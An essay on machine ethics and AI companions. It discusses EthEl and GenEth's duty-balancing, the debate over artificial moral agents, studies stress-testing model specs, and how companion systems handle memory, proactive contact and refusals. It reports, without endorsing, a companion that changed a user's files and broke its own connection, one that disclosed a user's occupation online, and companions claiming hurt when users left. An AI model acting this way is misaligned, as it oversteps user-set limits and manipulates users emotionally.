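Anderson and Anderson, a computer scientist and a philosopher, worked on this decision for more than a decade. They began with a dilemma that health workers often face. When a competent adult refuses a treatment, the health worker has to either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Their eldercare system, EthEl, has to make a similar choice when a patient ignores a reminder. It can leave the patient alone or notify an overseer, usually a doctor.

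The system's ethical theory comes from the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several *prima facie* duties, each binding unless another duty outweighs it. The three that matter here are preventing harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy. Defenders of the theory say it is intuitively obvious which duty should prevail in a particular case, but a robot needs a procedure for deciding, even if intuition may be enough for a nurse.

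Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, give every action a score on every duty. A positive number means that the action satisfies the duty and a negative number means that it violates it. In their example, a patient is refusing medication and would come to some harm without it:

| Duty | Notify the overseer | Do not notify | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
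| Minimise harm | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| Maximise respect for autonomy | −1 | +1 | −2 |

The last column is the score for notifying minus the score for not notifying. Notifying is two degrees better on harm and two degrees worse on autonomy. Anderson and Anderson judge that preventing harm is more important in this case, so the robot should notify. But the scores alone don't settle that, since the differences add up to zero. The robot also needs a principle for deciding how much fulfilment of one duty justifies a given violation of another.

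### Learning the principle from cases

Anderson and Anderson didn't write this principle themselves. They had a program infer it from cases in which they believed ethicists agree about the right answer. Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, describe the later version of this program, GenEth, which works in dialogue with an ethicist:

1. The ethicist describes a dilemma and two possible actions, then enters example cases. For each case, the ethicist says which features matter, to what degree each action has them, and which action is right.
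2. GenEth infers a duty from each feature. If the right action involves less harm, for instance, there is a duty to minimise harm.
3. It converts each case into a row of differences, like the last column of the table. Swapping the two actions reverses the signs and produces an example of a wrong answer.
4. It starts with a principle so general that it accepts every answer, right or wrong, and adds conditions until the principle accepts all the right answers and none of the wrong ones.

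When the ethicist gives opposite verdicts on two cases with identical scores, GenEth reports a contradiction. The ethicist then has to either name a feature that distinguishes the cases or use a finer scale. This is probably the most useful step for the ethicist, who may not have noticed what the verdict depended on.

In their first experiment, on the health worker's dilemma, Anderson and Anderson scored three duties from −2 to +2, which allowed for 18 possible cases. The program learned from four of them, with their reversals, and then gave the correct answer in the other 14. This perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because the cases were very similar and the answers counted as correct came from the Andersons' reading of a single book on medical decisions. They assumed that bioethicists would agree with it. The program did produce a sensible principle, that a health worker should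 challenge a refusal if the patient's decision isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would involve either any harm or a severe loss of benefit. As far as the Andersons knew, nobody had stated this principle before.

For medication reminders, GenEth later produced a principle with three clauses. Harm and autonomy ran from −1 to +1 and benefit from −2 to +2. If Δ stands for the score for notifying minus the score for not notifying, the robot should notify the overseer when

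- Δharm ≥ 1, or
- Δbenefit ≥ 3, or
- Δharm ≥ −1 and Δbenefit ≥ −3 and Δautonomy ≥ −1.

Here "harm" means the duty to minimise harm, so a higher score is better. For the case in the table, Δharm is 2. This satisfies the first clause, and the robot calls the overseer.

Suppose instead that the patient is refusing a vitamin tablet. Missing it does no harm, so both actions score 0 on the duty to prevent harm. Notifying scores +1 on benefit and −1 on autonomy, and leaving her alone scores the reverse. The differences are 0, 2 and −2, which satisfy none of the clauses, so the robot leaves her alone. If the tablet did her so much good that the benefit scores were +2 and −2, the difference in benefit would be 4, and the second clause would justify notifying.

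The principle is short enough for anyone to examine and find things to object to. Under the first clause, a difference of one degree on harm is enough to justify notifying the doctor, however much this reduces the patient's autonomy. The agent would notify the doctor about a patient who has thought carefully about a drug's side effects and decided to stop taking it, just as it would about one who is confused. The principle from the first experiment handled this better, because it allowed a challenge only if the decision wasn't fully autonomous. The third clause is also rather loose, since it holds even when the two actions score the same on everything and there seems to be no reason to bother a doctor. This happens because GenEth keeps the most general principle that fits its cases. More cases would probably help, as Anderson and Anderson say of a similar principle for assisted driving.

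### A refusal over the course of an afternoon

Refusing medication may be harmless at first but dangerous within hours, so EthEl has to account for time. The overseer tells it when the patient should take the medication, the most harm that missing it could do, the most good that taking it could do, and how many hours it would take for the harm to occur or the benefit to be lost. EthEl uses this information to calculate how the scores change over time. It reminds the patient when reminding becomes better than not reminding, and notifies the overseer when the patient has ignored reminders and notifying becomes better than not notifying. If missing a drug could cause serious harm within two hours, EthEl will notify the overseer much sooner than if the drug's benefit would fade over a day.

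Anderson and Anderson describe an imaginary afternoon with such a robot in an assisted living facility. The robot tells a resident that it is time for the medication that keeps him comfortable. He is talking with someone and says he'll take it later. Little is at stake yet, so the robot accepts the postponement and fetches a book for someone else. Later it reminds him again, because a doctor has said that he will soon be in a lot of pain without the drug. He ignores it. The robot explains why it can't accept another postponement, gets no answer and tells a nurse.

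This approach is much better than reminding the man about his tablets every ten minutes. The robot defers to him as long as doing so does little harm, and it tells him what it will do before it acts. It also chooses the best available action rather than only checking whether an action is permissible, so the same procedure can lead it to help someone as well as stop it from doing something.

*A Value Driven Agent* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017) applies the approach to Nao, a small humanoid robot. The robot's inputs include whether its battery is low, whether a reminder is due, and whether the patient has refused medication or been immobile for a long time. The robot scores six actions on seven duties and picks the action its principle ranks highest. Charging its battery is one of the six, since it needs power to help anyone.

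Anderson and Anderson propose checking such principles with an "Ethical Turing Test", which compares the machine's choices with an ethicist's in the same dilemmas. The test is stricter than asking whether the machine does as well as an ordinary person. However, it starts from a description of the dilemma in which somebody has already identified what matters. The woman with chest pain in the previous section would be an easy case for EthEl if a doctor had entered the possible harm and the number of hours. But she only said that her chest had hurt since supper, and a companion has to work out the right scores from that sentence by itself.

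Anderson and Anderson think it would be unwise to let autonomous machines operate in a domain where ethicists can't reach a consensus. They expect consensus in areas such as eldercare, partly because people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat each other. This is plausible for questions about medication. But people also ask companions whether to forgive a brother or leave a husband, and ethicists don't agree on the answers. Taken literally, the requirement of consensus would rule out any companion that talks about whatever its user brings up. Formosa and Ryan are more permissive, because disagreement doesn't stop human beings from making moral judgements when they have to choose. A companion can also often help the user think and leave the decision to her.

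### Is a safe machine enough?

All this assumes that machines should make moral judgements. Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins argued in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2019) that nobody had given a good reason for it. They use "artificial moral agent" to mean a robot that reasons about moral matters without real-time human input, and whose reasoning goes beyond safety and security. This is roughly Moor's explicit ethical agent.

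According to Formosa and Ryan and others, van Wynsberghe and Robbins begin by rejecting the claim that moral machines are inevitable because robots will increasingly work in morally important settings. They accept that robots will work in such settings, but point out that almost any machine can hurt someone, including a toaster, and nobody thinks toasters need moral reasoning. A lift door that might close on a passenger needs a sensor rather than moral reasoning. They conclude that if the purpose of building moral machines is to prevent harm, the real subject is safety, which engineers already know how to discuss.

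They also distinguish between being in a morally charged situation and having a moral role. Their example is Corti, a system that listens to emergency calls and advises the operator on whether the caller may be at risk of a heart attack. Corti is involved in matters of life and death, but the operator decides what to do. If a machine is too complex to predict, they would restrict where it operates. Nobody can predict AlphaGo's next move, for example, but this isn't a moral problem because all it can do is play the board game Go.

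Van Wynsberghe and Robbins are right that complexity and danger don't by themselves call for moral reasoning. Whether their argument covers companions depends on what remains once the machine is safe. Formosa and Ryan describe three kinds of situation in which they think safety runs out:

- **Harm through inaction.** A safe robot won't push anyone into a river, but it also won't try to rescue someone who has fallen in.
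- **One person's safety against another's.** A robotic triage nurse with too little medicine has to decide who gets it.
- **Safety against another value.** A robot built only for safety might try to make sure that a patient always takes her medication, and so ignore her right to refuse it.

They add that a machine needs to make such judgements itself only if handing them to a human would be impossible, too slow or otherwise inappropriate, and they give EthEl as an example of the last case.

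Companions meet the first and third situations all the time. A companion that says nothing objectionable to a man who hasn't left his flat for a month hasn't harmed him, but it may have failed him. Restricting the setting doesn't solve the problem either, because even if the supermarket limited its companion to talking about shopping, a customer would eventually mention that she has stopped eating.

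*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) collects separate replies from eight co-authors, who often disagree and share only the view that research on such machines is worthwhile. One of them, Fabio Fossa, proposes a test that fits companions well. If a task requires moral agency when a human does it, handing the whole task to an autonomous machine also hands over a moral role. Corti, software that assists emergency call operators, is no counterexample, because it does only part of the operator's job. Sitting up with a grieving widow requires moral agency in a human, so a company that fully automates it can't claim to have left out the moral part.

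Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could answer that in that case the company shouldn't automate it. The real disagreement seems to me to be more about which jobs to give machines than about how to program them. Fossa concedes that people could forbid such delegation but thinks it naive to expect them to decide on purely moral grounds. The Andersons, who are among the co-authors, point to the shortage of carers and think it ethically better to provide a robot assistant that behaves well than to leave someone without help at home. Their argument is good when no person would come anyway, but weaker when no one comes because a cheap machine is available.

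Alan Winfield, a roboticist who has built experimental ethical robots, sides partly with the critics. He agrees that explicit ethical agents aren't inevitable, and in 2019 he knew of none in real-world use, only a handful of laboratory prototypes. He values the research for what it might teach about moral behaviour but remains sceptical about deploying the machines. If they ever became practical, he would want a public consultation first and stricter oversight than for ordinary robots.

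Adam Poulsen would combine safety with moral judgement but give safety priority. He imagines an autonomous wheelchair that stops when something is in its way. It can also let an impatient user take over the steering, because independence matters to him, but it takes back control if he is about to hit someone. A companion could work the same way. Its provider would fix a few responses in advance, such as urging anyone with unexplained chest pain to get help at once, and leave the machine some discretion over everything else. The list of fixed responses has to be short, because a provider that treats every sad remark as a hazard leaves the machine little room to act as a companion.

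Alejandro Rosas, another co-author, thinks that the healthcare robots of 2019 needed to be only implicit ethical agents, following rules of the form "if the facts are these, do this". But he makes an exception for a robot meant to make a patient feel cared for in a sense related to love and friendship. He thinks it could hardly do this without imitating emotions and adjusting them to many different situations, and that it might need to do its own moral reasoning. What Rosas treats as a special case fairly describes what companion providers now sell.

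Ben Byford suspects that much of the disagreement is semantic, because the same decision procedure could be called a moral feature or a safety feature. He has a point, because if a "safe" companion must protect its user from loneliness, humiliation and lost independence as well as physical injury, it has to do nearly everything a moral one does. But safety isn't enough if it means only preventing physical injury, as it does for a lift door.

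### The user's values and the user's feelings

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also ask what a robot should do when an elderly woman at home tells it to fetch her another drink, which might be bad for her health. Formosa and Ryan consider what a relative should do. They say it depends on things like how drunk she is, but that the relative should usually get her the drink. People don't normally force the healthiest choice on each other.

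EthEl applies the same principle to every patient, but a robot could instead follow its user's values. Misselhorn argues that even if machines should never replace human carers, a care system for old people will often have to regulate its own behaviour morally. She proposes a software module without fixed moral standards, which would learn how a particular user ranks values such as privacy and health and then act on that ranking, making the system a "moral avatar" of the user. One woman might want her daughter to hear about every missed tablet. Her neighbour, who has the same illness, might accept a greater risk so that her children aren't told what she does in her own home. An avatar would treat the two women's refusals differently, whereas EthEl would score them alike.

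This accounts for autonomy better than a single score between −1 and +1 can, and it doesn't require ethicists to agree on everything. But it only works if the user has fairly settled values and can convey them, so it suits someone who is physically frail much better than someone with advancing dementia. The user's values may also be bad for other people. For example, a companion shouldn't help a man keep watch on his daughter because he ranks family honour above everything else.

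What people say they want at a given moment may not reflect their values. The woman with chest pain didn't want to make a fuss, and a crude avatar would respect this and let her go to bed. A better one would have learned that she looks forward to her grandson's visits and doesn't want to die, and would tell her to call an ambulance. But to do this it has to interpret her values, which means making a judgement that she didn't make. A provider could then describe almost anything the companion does as following her deeper values.

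*Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* argues instead that a properly programmed machine may eventually have only one duty, which is to satisfice expected welfare, meaning to achieve enough of it rather than as much as possible. The drink would then be acceptable as long as the woman could expect to remain well enough with it. This is simpler than balancing several duties, and it leaves her some room to live as she likes. But her own choice would then seem to matter only for its effect on her welfare, and many people would object to a robot that overruled them for the sake of their welfare, even if it was right about their health.

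Both approaches assume that a machine can be ethical by working from a list of values. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins question this, because emotions seem to play an important part in human decisions and a machine has none. Yorick Wilks, who organised the Oxford forum on companions, held that ethics rests on sentiment. On this view, which goes back to David Hume, people first feel that something is wrong and then come up with a principle to explain the feeling. A programmer who codes the principles would therefore leave out the feelings that produce ethical behaviour.

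Wilks therefore proposes a companion that explains conduct. It would know its owner well and could explain the owner's actions, or its own, in moral terms that other people could understand and discuss. Suppose a man has shouted at his carer. His companion might suggest that he was frightened of losing his independence and took it out on her, and that he probably owes her an apology. This could be valuable, since many people find such things hard to say. However, if people often make up their explanations after the event, there is no reason to expect a companion's to be better. Its owner would also find a flattering explanation the easiest to accept.

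In their contribution to Poulsen and colleagues, the Andersons say that an ethical robot shouldn't have feelings, because people get carried away by theirs and behave badly. But they insist that it must recognise the feelings of the people around it and deal with them properly. For a companion, this is the harder requirement. A scoring system can represent distress as a number once somebody has noticed it, but noticing it in a short reply from a man who always says he's fine takes the familiarity people gain from living among others. Language models have at least been trained on a great deal of what such people write.

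### Written norms for language models

Developers of language models mostly publish documents describing how a model should behave and train it towards that behaviour. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 contains a few absolute prohibitions, but most of it explains reasons and relies on the model's judgement. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, sets out whose instructions take priority and illustrates its norms with example conversations. Both approaches are hybrids in Formosa and Ryan's sense, since principles written by people shape a system that learns from cases.

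The two documents give similar guidance on dependence. Anthropic's constitution allows people to rely on Claude when they would endorse that reliance on reflection. Claude can give emotional support to someone who turns to it, but should also help the person find support elsewhere. The constitution says people should return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because it does them good and not out of compulsion. The October 2025 revision of the Model Spec says the model should support users' ties with other people and avoid language that could encourage isolation or emotional reliance on it.

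These norms are sensible but very hard to score. Anderson and Anderson could ask a doctor how many hours a patient has before a missed dose does harm, but nobody can say how many evenings of conversation a lonely man can have before support becomes dependence. He may never have considered whether, on reflection, he would endorse his reliance, so the model has to estimate both from what he writes.

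*Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) suggests that models apply norms of this kind unevenly. It compared several models' answers to realistic moral dilemmas with people's answers. The models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. Most also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could flip when the question was worded the other way round. A carer who asked "Should I tell the doctor?" might get different advice from one who asked "Should I keep this to myself?" EthEl can't make this mistake because it takes only the scores as input.

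*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight et al., 2025) tested the documents as well as the models. The researchers generated a large number of requests in which two legitimate principles conflict and gave them to models from several companies, which frequently chose differently. Where OpenAI's models disagreed with one another, they were much more likely to violate the company's published specification. The specification was partly at fault because it contained conflicts and gaps, and the models used as judges often disagreed about whether a reply complied. GenEth would have stopped at such a conflict and asked the ethicist to resolve it, but a long document has no such mechanism, so its writers have to look for the conflicts themselves.

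Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) built a benchmark called *INTIMA* from users' descriptions of their attachments to chatbots. All the models they tested gave replies that reinforced companionship much more often than replies that maintained boundaries. This suggests that a model's usual replies can conflict with a norm about dependence, though it doesn't prove that the models harmed anyone, because warmth isn't a fault in itself. Companies have since replaced the models in these three studies, and the newer ones may do better. The tests are still worth repeating on each new model, because publishing a norm doesn't show that the model follows it.

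Whether written norms make a language model an explicit ethical agent depends on when the norms are used. EthEl applies its principle each time it decides, but Anderson and Anderson claim only that it "minimally" qualifies, in a narrow domain. In a language model, the norms may have had most of their effect during training, when people and other programs used them to decide which replies to reward. In that case, the model would look more like an implicit ethical agent. Rosas, similarly, would count only robots that have an explicit set of normative principles to draw on when they decide.

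Formosa and Ryan are more generous, and count a neural network trained on ethical data as potentially an explicit ethical agent if it can adjust its behaviour to fit new situations. Language models can clearly do this to some extent, and some of them write out their reasoning before they reply, in which they may mention a principle and apply it. If the reasoning determines the reply, it is hard to deny that the model is using the principle. But a model that changes its advice with the wording of the question is responding to something other than the principle it mentions.

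One way to find out would be to change the norm. If someone lowered the threshold in EthEl's second clause from 3 to 2, anyone could predict that the robot would start calling the doctor about the vitamin tablet. If Anthropic or OpenAI rewrote a sentence about emotional reliance, the company would have to retrain the model and then talk to it for a long time to see what had changed.

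## The role and settings a companion is given before it speaks

Training determines only part of what a companion does. Before the first conversation, someone also gives it a role, such as friend, carer or tutor, and chooses what it will store about the user and whether it may message her first. Because of these choices, two companions that run on the same language model can treat people very differently, and the user usually can't see why.

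### One reply from two chatbots

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he is lonely and depressed and has nobody to talk to, and it replies that it can't discuss his personal life and that he should look for help elsewhere. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar exchange to show how much depends on the chatbot's role. The reply would look like a fault if the chatbot were a mental health screener in a wellness app, but for a maths tutor it might look like a sensible way to keep the lessons on maths. The man might still be frustrated with the tutor, but he would find its answer easier to accept.

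They attribute this to each kind of relationship having its own relational norms, which are shared expectations about what the partners should and shouldn't do for each other. These norms cover four functions: care, transaction, hierarchy and mating. For example, friends are supposed to help each other without keeping track of who owes what, while a shopkeeper and a customer may keep exact accounts. The norms can also differ between the two partners. A boss may give orders to an employee, but not the other way around.

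A companion complicates this because its provider is always a third party to the relationship. Someone who pays a monthly fee for an AI girlfriend has a romance with the character and a contract with the company. The company may charge the user, but a girlfriend who charged for affection would break the norms of her role.

In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Interaction*, Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues asked 432 US adults whether they expect the same things of machines as of humans in these roles, covering all four functions and seven types of relationship. Such surveys are useful to designers, but they can't settle what a companion ought to do, because people who have only used bad chatbots may expect too little.

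The tutor's role also excuses less than the example suggests. A human maths teacher shouldn't try to treat a pupil's depression, but most people would think badly of one who simply changed the subject. Roles can also change over time. *The Code That Binds Us* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) describes a young person who is learning to code with an AI tutor and starts confiding in it. A user may want a general-purpose assistant to be a secretary in the morning and a confidant at night, so its developer can't know in advance which norms will apply.

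### Four values and four risks

Manzini and colleagues therefore look for values that any relationship with an assistant should respect, whatever the assistant's role. They set only a minimum standard, below which a relationship is inappropriate, and leave people free to decide what else they want from an assistant. Most of these researchers work at Google DeepMind or Google Research, which build such systems.

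The first consideration is whether the relationship benefits the user. One that never does, or whose burdens consistently outweigh its benefits, is probably inappropriate. The corresponding risk is that the companion directly harms the user, emotionally or physically, through abuse or bad advice. For instance, a New Zealand supermarket's AI meal planner recommended a drink that would have produced chlorine gas.

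Human flourishing concerns the longer term, and especially a person's chance to develop. The risk is a relationship without friction. One Replika user said that people come with "baggage, attitude, ego", but that she was in control with her companion. Manzini and colleagues worry that developers who optimise for what users want today will never build anything that helps people become who they want to be. They don't insist that everybody use an assistant for self-improvement.

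Autonomy means acting on one's own motives. A user's autonomy is at risk when she depends emotionally on an assistant, because whoever controls the assistant can exploit her attachment, perhaps to get her to reveal more about herself. She can't push back as she would with a person, because the assistant has no feelings that her anger or disappointment could affect.

The last value, care, is a commitment to meeting another person's needs. Manzini and colleagues imagine a visually impaired man who doesn't sign up for a programme that would help him get around the city, because his AI assistant already does this. If the developer then drops the feature, he is left without either kind of help. People may come to depend on a service in practical ways while its developer makes no matching commitment to them.

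### Which of a friend's norms a companion inherits

Manzini and colleagues accept that an assistant can simulate caring but can't truly care, if caring involves feeling concern. They discuss only systems that aren't conscious and take no side on whether an AI could ever be. One might conclude that the norms of friendship don't apply to companions, since a human friend who felt nothing would be a fraud.

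But many of those norms are about conduct. A friend should be glad at good news, which takes feeling, but should also keep secrets and notice when someone has stopped eating. A paid carer who dislikes a patient still has to come when he rings. It seems reasonable to hold a companion in a carer's role to the same standard. The patient needs a response, and the provider has led him to expect one by selling him a carer.

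A role also gives its holder claims on the other person, and most of these shouldn't carry over to a companion. A human friend can say that she is hurt because nobody has phoned, and can ask for help in return. A companion with no feelings to hurt has no such claim. Manzini and colleagues also advise developers against messages suggesting that the companion missed the user, because these can create emotional dependence. A companion cast as a friend should therefore take on a friend's duties, so far as these concern conduct, without a friend's right to be missed or visited. Developers may well have the opposite commercial incentive, because a friend's duties cost money to build and test, while a companion that seems hurt by a user's absence may bring that user back.

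Manzini and colleagues also ask developers to show an attitude of care. They say a company whose users depend on it for essential needs should learn from those users what they need. It should also work with experts, or leave those needs alone if it lacks the competence to meet them. They compare this with the duty of care that doctors and therapists owe, though they don't claim exactly the same rules apply. Three of them make a similar argument with James Evans of the University of Chicago in *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues, 2025). They say developers should acknowledge a duty of care to users who invest emotionally or financially in a companion, and that AI agents should complement human relationships rather than replace them.

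Moving care to the developer raises a difficulty because caring well requires understanding a particular person, and the developer has never met her. The companion may store a year of details about her, but it isn't concerned for her. The developer can care for her only through what it builds, and much of that consists of settings.

### What companions and assistants remember

*A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) examined such settings in twelve open-source repositories, which are public collections of a project's code and documents. Four were companion systems, four were assistants for everyday tasks, one (Letta Code) was presented as both, and three were components for adding to other systems. The study compared their memory, persona, proactive contact, background activity and external actions. The researchers chose the twelve for contrast from 93 eligible projects, so they aren't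 a representative sample.

Feng and colleagues read the code, the instructions to the models and the documentation, but did not run the systems. Their findings therefore describe how developers set the systems up, not how any of the systems behaved with a user.

Companions and assistants had much the same mechanisms. Systems of both kinds stored memories, ran the model on a timer and contacted the user unprompted. They differed mainly in what their developers used these mechanisms for.

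Assistants and companions can be given different instructions about what to remember. GAIA, an assistant, is instructed to treat only the user's own statements as evidence about her. Miru, a companion, also stores the model's impressions of her. If she says she is too tired to visit her sister, GAIA should record at most that she was tired, but Miru might record that she resents her family. She never said so and may never learn that the note exists, but it could affect the advice she gets about her sister for months. This difference between assistants and companions isn't strict, since the companion N.E.K.O records the user's corrections and the assistant Sentient stores facts about health and relationships.

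Updating or deleting a memory may not remove it. GAIA and the companion pulse keep outdated facts alongside the new ones, and the assistant Leon erases deleted records only after a retention period. Ombre Brain, a memory component, imitates human forgetting by scoring each memory, partly on importance and emotional intensity, and archiving those with low scores. It would therefore tend to keep a terrible evening that the user might want to forget, and archive an ordinary one that the user might want to remember.

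A companion's persona can change through the same mechanism. The companion pulse keeps records of itself, the user and their relationship, and it prompts the model to revise any record that has stayed the same for 30 days. After 90 days, the prompt emphasizes growth more. Leon also keeps a record of itself, but that record covers habits of service, such as how best to help.

### A quiet afternoon

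The systems in the study differ most clearly in what they do when the user is away. If she doesn't open the application for an afternoon, Sentient, the assistant, may use the time to merge duplicate records about her and resolve contradictions in them. In pulse, a timer activates the model and offers it a choice of exploration, creation, outreach or rest. Even if the model chooses rest, the program saves a short note about the episode and includes it in later prompts. The companion can then tell her about its afternoon, and she may feel that it has a life of its own.

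Some systems also interpret a user's absence. Miru's instructions describe silence as a possible sign of restraint and a long absence as a possible sign of coldness. The assistants mostly treat an absence as time for maintenance. A woman who spends a week with her grandchildren has done nothing to a machine, so a setting that treats her week away as coldness gives the companion a friend's claim on her without the feelings that could justify it.

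The systems also contact her for different reasons. GAIA acts unprompted only on explicit reminders and tasks it is tracking, and Sentient uses a model to judge whether a suggestion is worth sending. Miru may send a light greeting because she has been silent for a long time, and N.E.K.O invites users to play small games. Feng and colleagues point out that a user can dismiss a reminder as useless, but a "thinking of you" message isn't meant to be useful, so turning it down can feel like rejecting somebody.

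### Who enforces a "no"

It matters a great deal what happens after she turns it down. In the four systems below, the same refusal has very different results.

| System | After the user declines | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|
| N.E.K.O (companion) | The next game invitation waits longer | Code |
| Leon (assistant) | Similar suggestions come less often | Code, once a model has judged that she refused |
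| GAIA (assistant) | The model should not repeat the offer | An instruction in the prompt |
| Miru (companion) | Her response goes into the record of the relationship | How the model later uses the record |

A prompt here is the text used to instruct the model how to behave. Correctly written code that blocks messages at night will block them every night. A prompt containing the instruction "don't write at night" works only when the model follows it, and language models don't always follow instructions. When a companion stays quiet at night, nobody can tell from the conversation whether code or a prompt is the reason.

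The difference also helps show who is responsible. When Miru or Sentient sends an unwanted message, the developer's checks have missed a situation. When GAIA does, the model has probably failed to follow an instruction. An add-on called dylan-heartbeat sends the user's phone whatever the model writes, unless the model produces a specific marker for taking no action. An unwanted message from that system may mean that it is working as designed, and the person to ask about it is whoever chose that default.

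Feng and colleagues want systems to store refusals as rules and to send nothing unless the model actively decides to. This is right for a plain refusal, which should be binding, but elsewhere code is a poor substitute for judgement. For example, N.E.K.O pauses contact after the user says goodbye. That is usually considerate, but a fixed rule of this kind would also apply to a worrying goodbye.

### Users who write the settings themselves

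For the second part of the study, Feng and colleagues interviewed ten women, aged 19 to 37, who had built or modified their own companions, mostly on top of general-purpose models such as Claude and ChatGPT. Nine described the companion as a romantic partner. Six had no programming experience when they started.

Users who knew how the mechanism worked still experienced the companion as somebody. One woman had set a timer to wake her companion. After one scheduled wake-up, it searched the website of a school she had once said she regretted not attending, and she was moved. "Waking him up was programmed," she said, but she considered what he did next his own decision. Feng and colleagues conclude that people perceive autonomy where the settings leave the model a choice. A developer can therefore make a companion seem more independent by leaving more choices open.

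That experience influenced what the women built. One deleted much of her instructions to her companion because it had strongly objected that they were too controlling. Another connected her companion to an email account so that it could write to pen pals without her reading the letters. Those letters went to real people who had no part in the arrangement, though giving a companion some privacy can seem only fair to someone who treats it as a partner.

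The women kept some limits on what their companions could do outside the conversation. One let hers order takeaway meals but had to confirm each purchase. Another found that hers had changed files on her computer and broken its own messaging connection, and only then restricted it to reading files. A third intervened when her companion revealed her occupation in a forum post.

Feng and colleagues suggest that users should always be able to inspect and correct both records about themselves and any actions that affect the world outside the relationship. The companion's diary can stay unread. This seems a good compromise, although a diary about the relationship will often contain guesses about the user, and those would have to count as records about her.

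The interviews are weak evidence about users in general because the women came from one social media platform, nearly all were in romantic relationships with their companions, and nobody checked their accounts of their own systems. Most people also don't write their companion's settings. A company writes them and may change them later. Feng and colleagues couldn't inspect commercial products.

### From a design trait to a harm

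None of this shows that the settings hurt anybody, but *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) offers a way of working out how they might. It traces possible paths from common causes to traits of companions, and from those traits to harms. The causes include commercial incentives, training to maximise engagement, and designing for believability, which means encouraging users to suspend their disbelief that the companion has emotions and desires. The harms include reduced autonomy, deception and poorer human relationships.

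One of the traits is the lack of a natural endpoint. Human relationships end when people move away, lose interest or die, but a digital companion can go on indefinitely, and its designers may never have considered how a user would leave. If they have also made it believable, a user may come to feel that it needs her. Some Replika users have described guilt and shame at "abandoning" a companion by deleting their account or leaving it idle, and companions have reportedly replied that they were hurt or afraid. A user who keeps coming back for these reasons has lost some autonomy and probably some happiness.

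Every arrow on this path is a hypothesis. Knox and colleagues say that their causal claims are speculative, and they included a trait if they found it plausibly harmful. Users do express guilt in the posts they cite, but people who post about their guilt may be unusual. A trait could also lead to a benefit, since a widow who has outlived her friends may value a companion because it won't leave. Researchers could test the idea by giving some new users a companion with a planned ending and others the same companion without one, then comparing how free each group felt to stop using it.

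The map also depends on what counts as harm. Knox and colleagues say a companion harms someone if she is worse off overall than she would have been without it or with a more responsibly designed one. The second comparison is demanding, because a companion could improve a lonely man's life and still harm him if a more responsible design would have left him happier. They also say that failing to benefit someone isn't a harm, but it isn't obvious how to tell the two apart.

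The map still helps a designer see where she could intervene. The death of a neglected Tamagotchi upset children in the 1990s. In some versions, the pet could instead grow up, find a partner and leave. The relationship ended either way, but the second ending gave the child less to feel guilty about.

### Designing ElliQ

ElliQ is a talking robot for older people who live alone. It looks like a desk lamp with a touch screen beside it, and it has no face. *Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, preprint, August 2026) analyses the documents that guided ElliQ's design. One co-author, Dor Skuler, is the chief executive of Intuition Robotics, which makes ElliQ, and another is an employee. Two co-authors wrote or contributed to the documents, so the preprint is better evidence of how the company thinks than of how well the robot behaves.

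Skuler drafted the first principles in 2016, before there was a product, and the team revised them as problems arose. They asked what kind of AI they would trust to live with their own parents. The resulting code of ethics has six principles, and several deal with the choices that Feng and colleagues found in the repositories.

According to the code, the robot limits how often it initiates contact each day, so that users don't come to rely on it too much, and encourages them to see or phone other people. This is nearly the opposite of a companion that writes because its user has been silent. The company also promises never to use the relationship to sell the user anything more. ElliQ has a fixed persona, friendly and encouraging, and internal guidance lists things it would never say or do even if the user asked. It can track medication, for example, but can't access financial data.

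The team also had to decide whose companion ElliQ was. A daughter might pay for the robot and want to know what her mother tells it, or want it to make her mother exercise. The developers discussed this as a question of the AI's loyalty and decided in favour of the mother. ElliQ shares her data only with her permission, and it presents a caregiver's suggested goal as a proposal she can decline. Health professionals can set some goals themselves, such as medication instructions, if she has connected the robot to them.

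These are thoughtful choices, and the team could hardly have made them without asking what the robot's role was. But the code is vague about the hardest cases. It states that the user's benefit is always paramount and that the user's wishes guide every decision, but not which should prevail when a lonely user wants to talk to the robot all day. The daily limit applies only to conversations that ElliQ starts, and the code doesn't specify a number.

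Berlinger and colleagues didn't test whether the robot follows the code. They also don't say which of its limits are built into the software and which are only instructions to a language model. A woman living alone with ElliQ therefore can't tell from their paper whether the company has guaranteed the daily limit or only instructed the model to observe it.

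## What the companion tells the user about itself

A person living alone with a companion can't inspect its settings, so they have to judge what it is from how it looks and what it says. If a chatbot introduces itself by saying, "I'm Anna. I've been looking forward to meeting you, and I used to be a nurse, so ask me anything," the user could wrongly believe that it is human, has feelings about them, and is qualified to give medical advice.

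He could lose one of these beliefs and keep the others. A notice above the conversation saying that Anna is an AI would correct the belief that she is human. It might do little to change his belief about her feelings, because people who know they are talking to a program can still feel that it likes them. It might not affect his trust in her advice at all, since an AI with some medical training doesn't sound impossible. People can also be wrong about what a companion can do, and a man who assumes that Anna can call an ambulance may not call one himself.

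Whether Anna deceives him depends partly on the definition of deception. Prescott and Robillard (2022), in *Designing Socially Assistive Robots*, follow the philosopher John Danaher in defining it as using signals or representations to give a false or misleading impression, which a machine with no intentions can do. Dreiman, in *Older Adults, Carebots, and Deceit*, uses a definition that requires an intention to cause a false belief, which would make the people behind the machine the deceivers.

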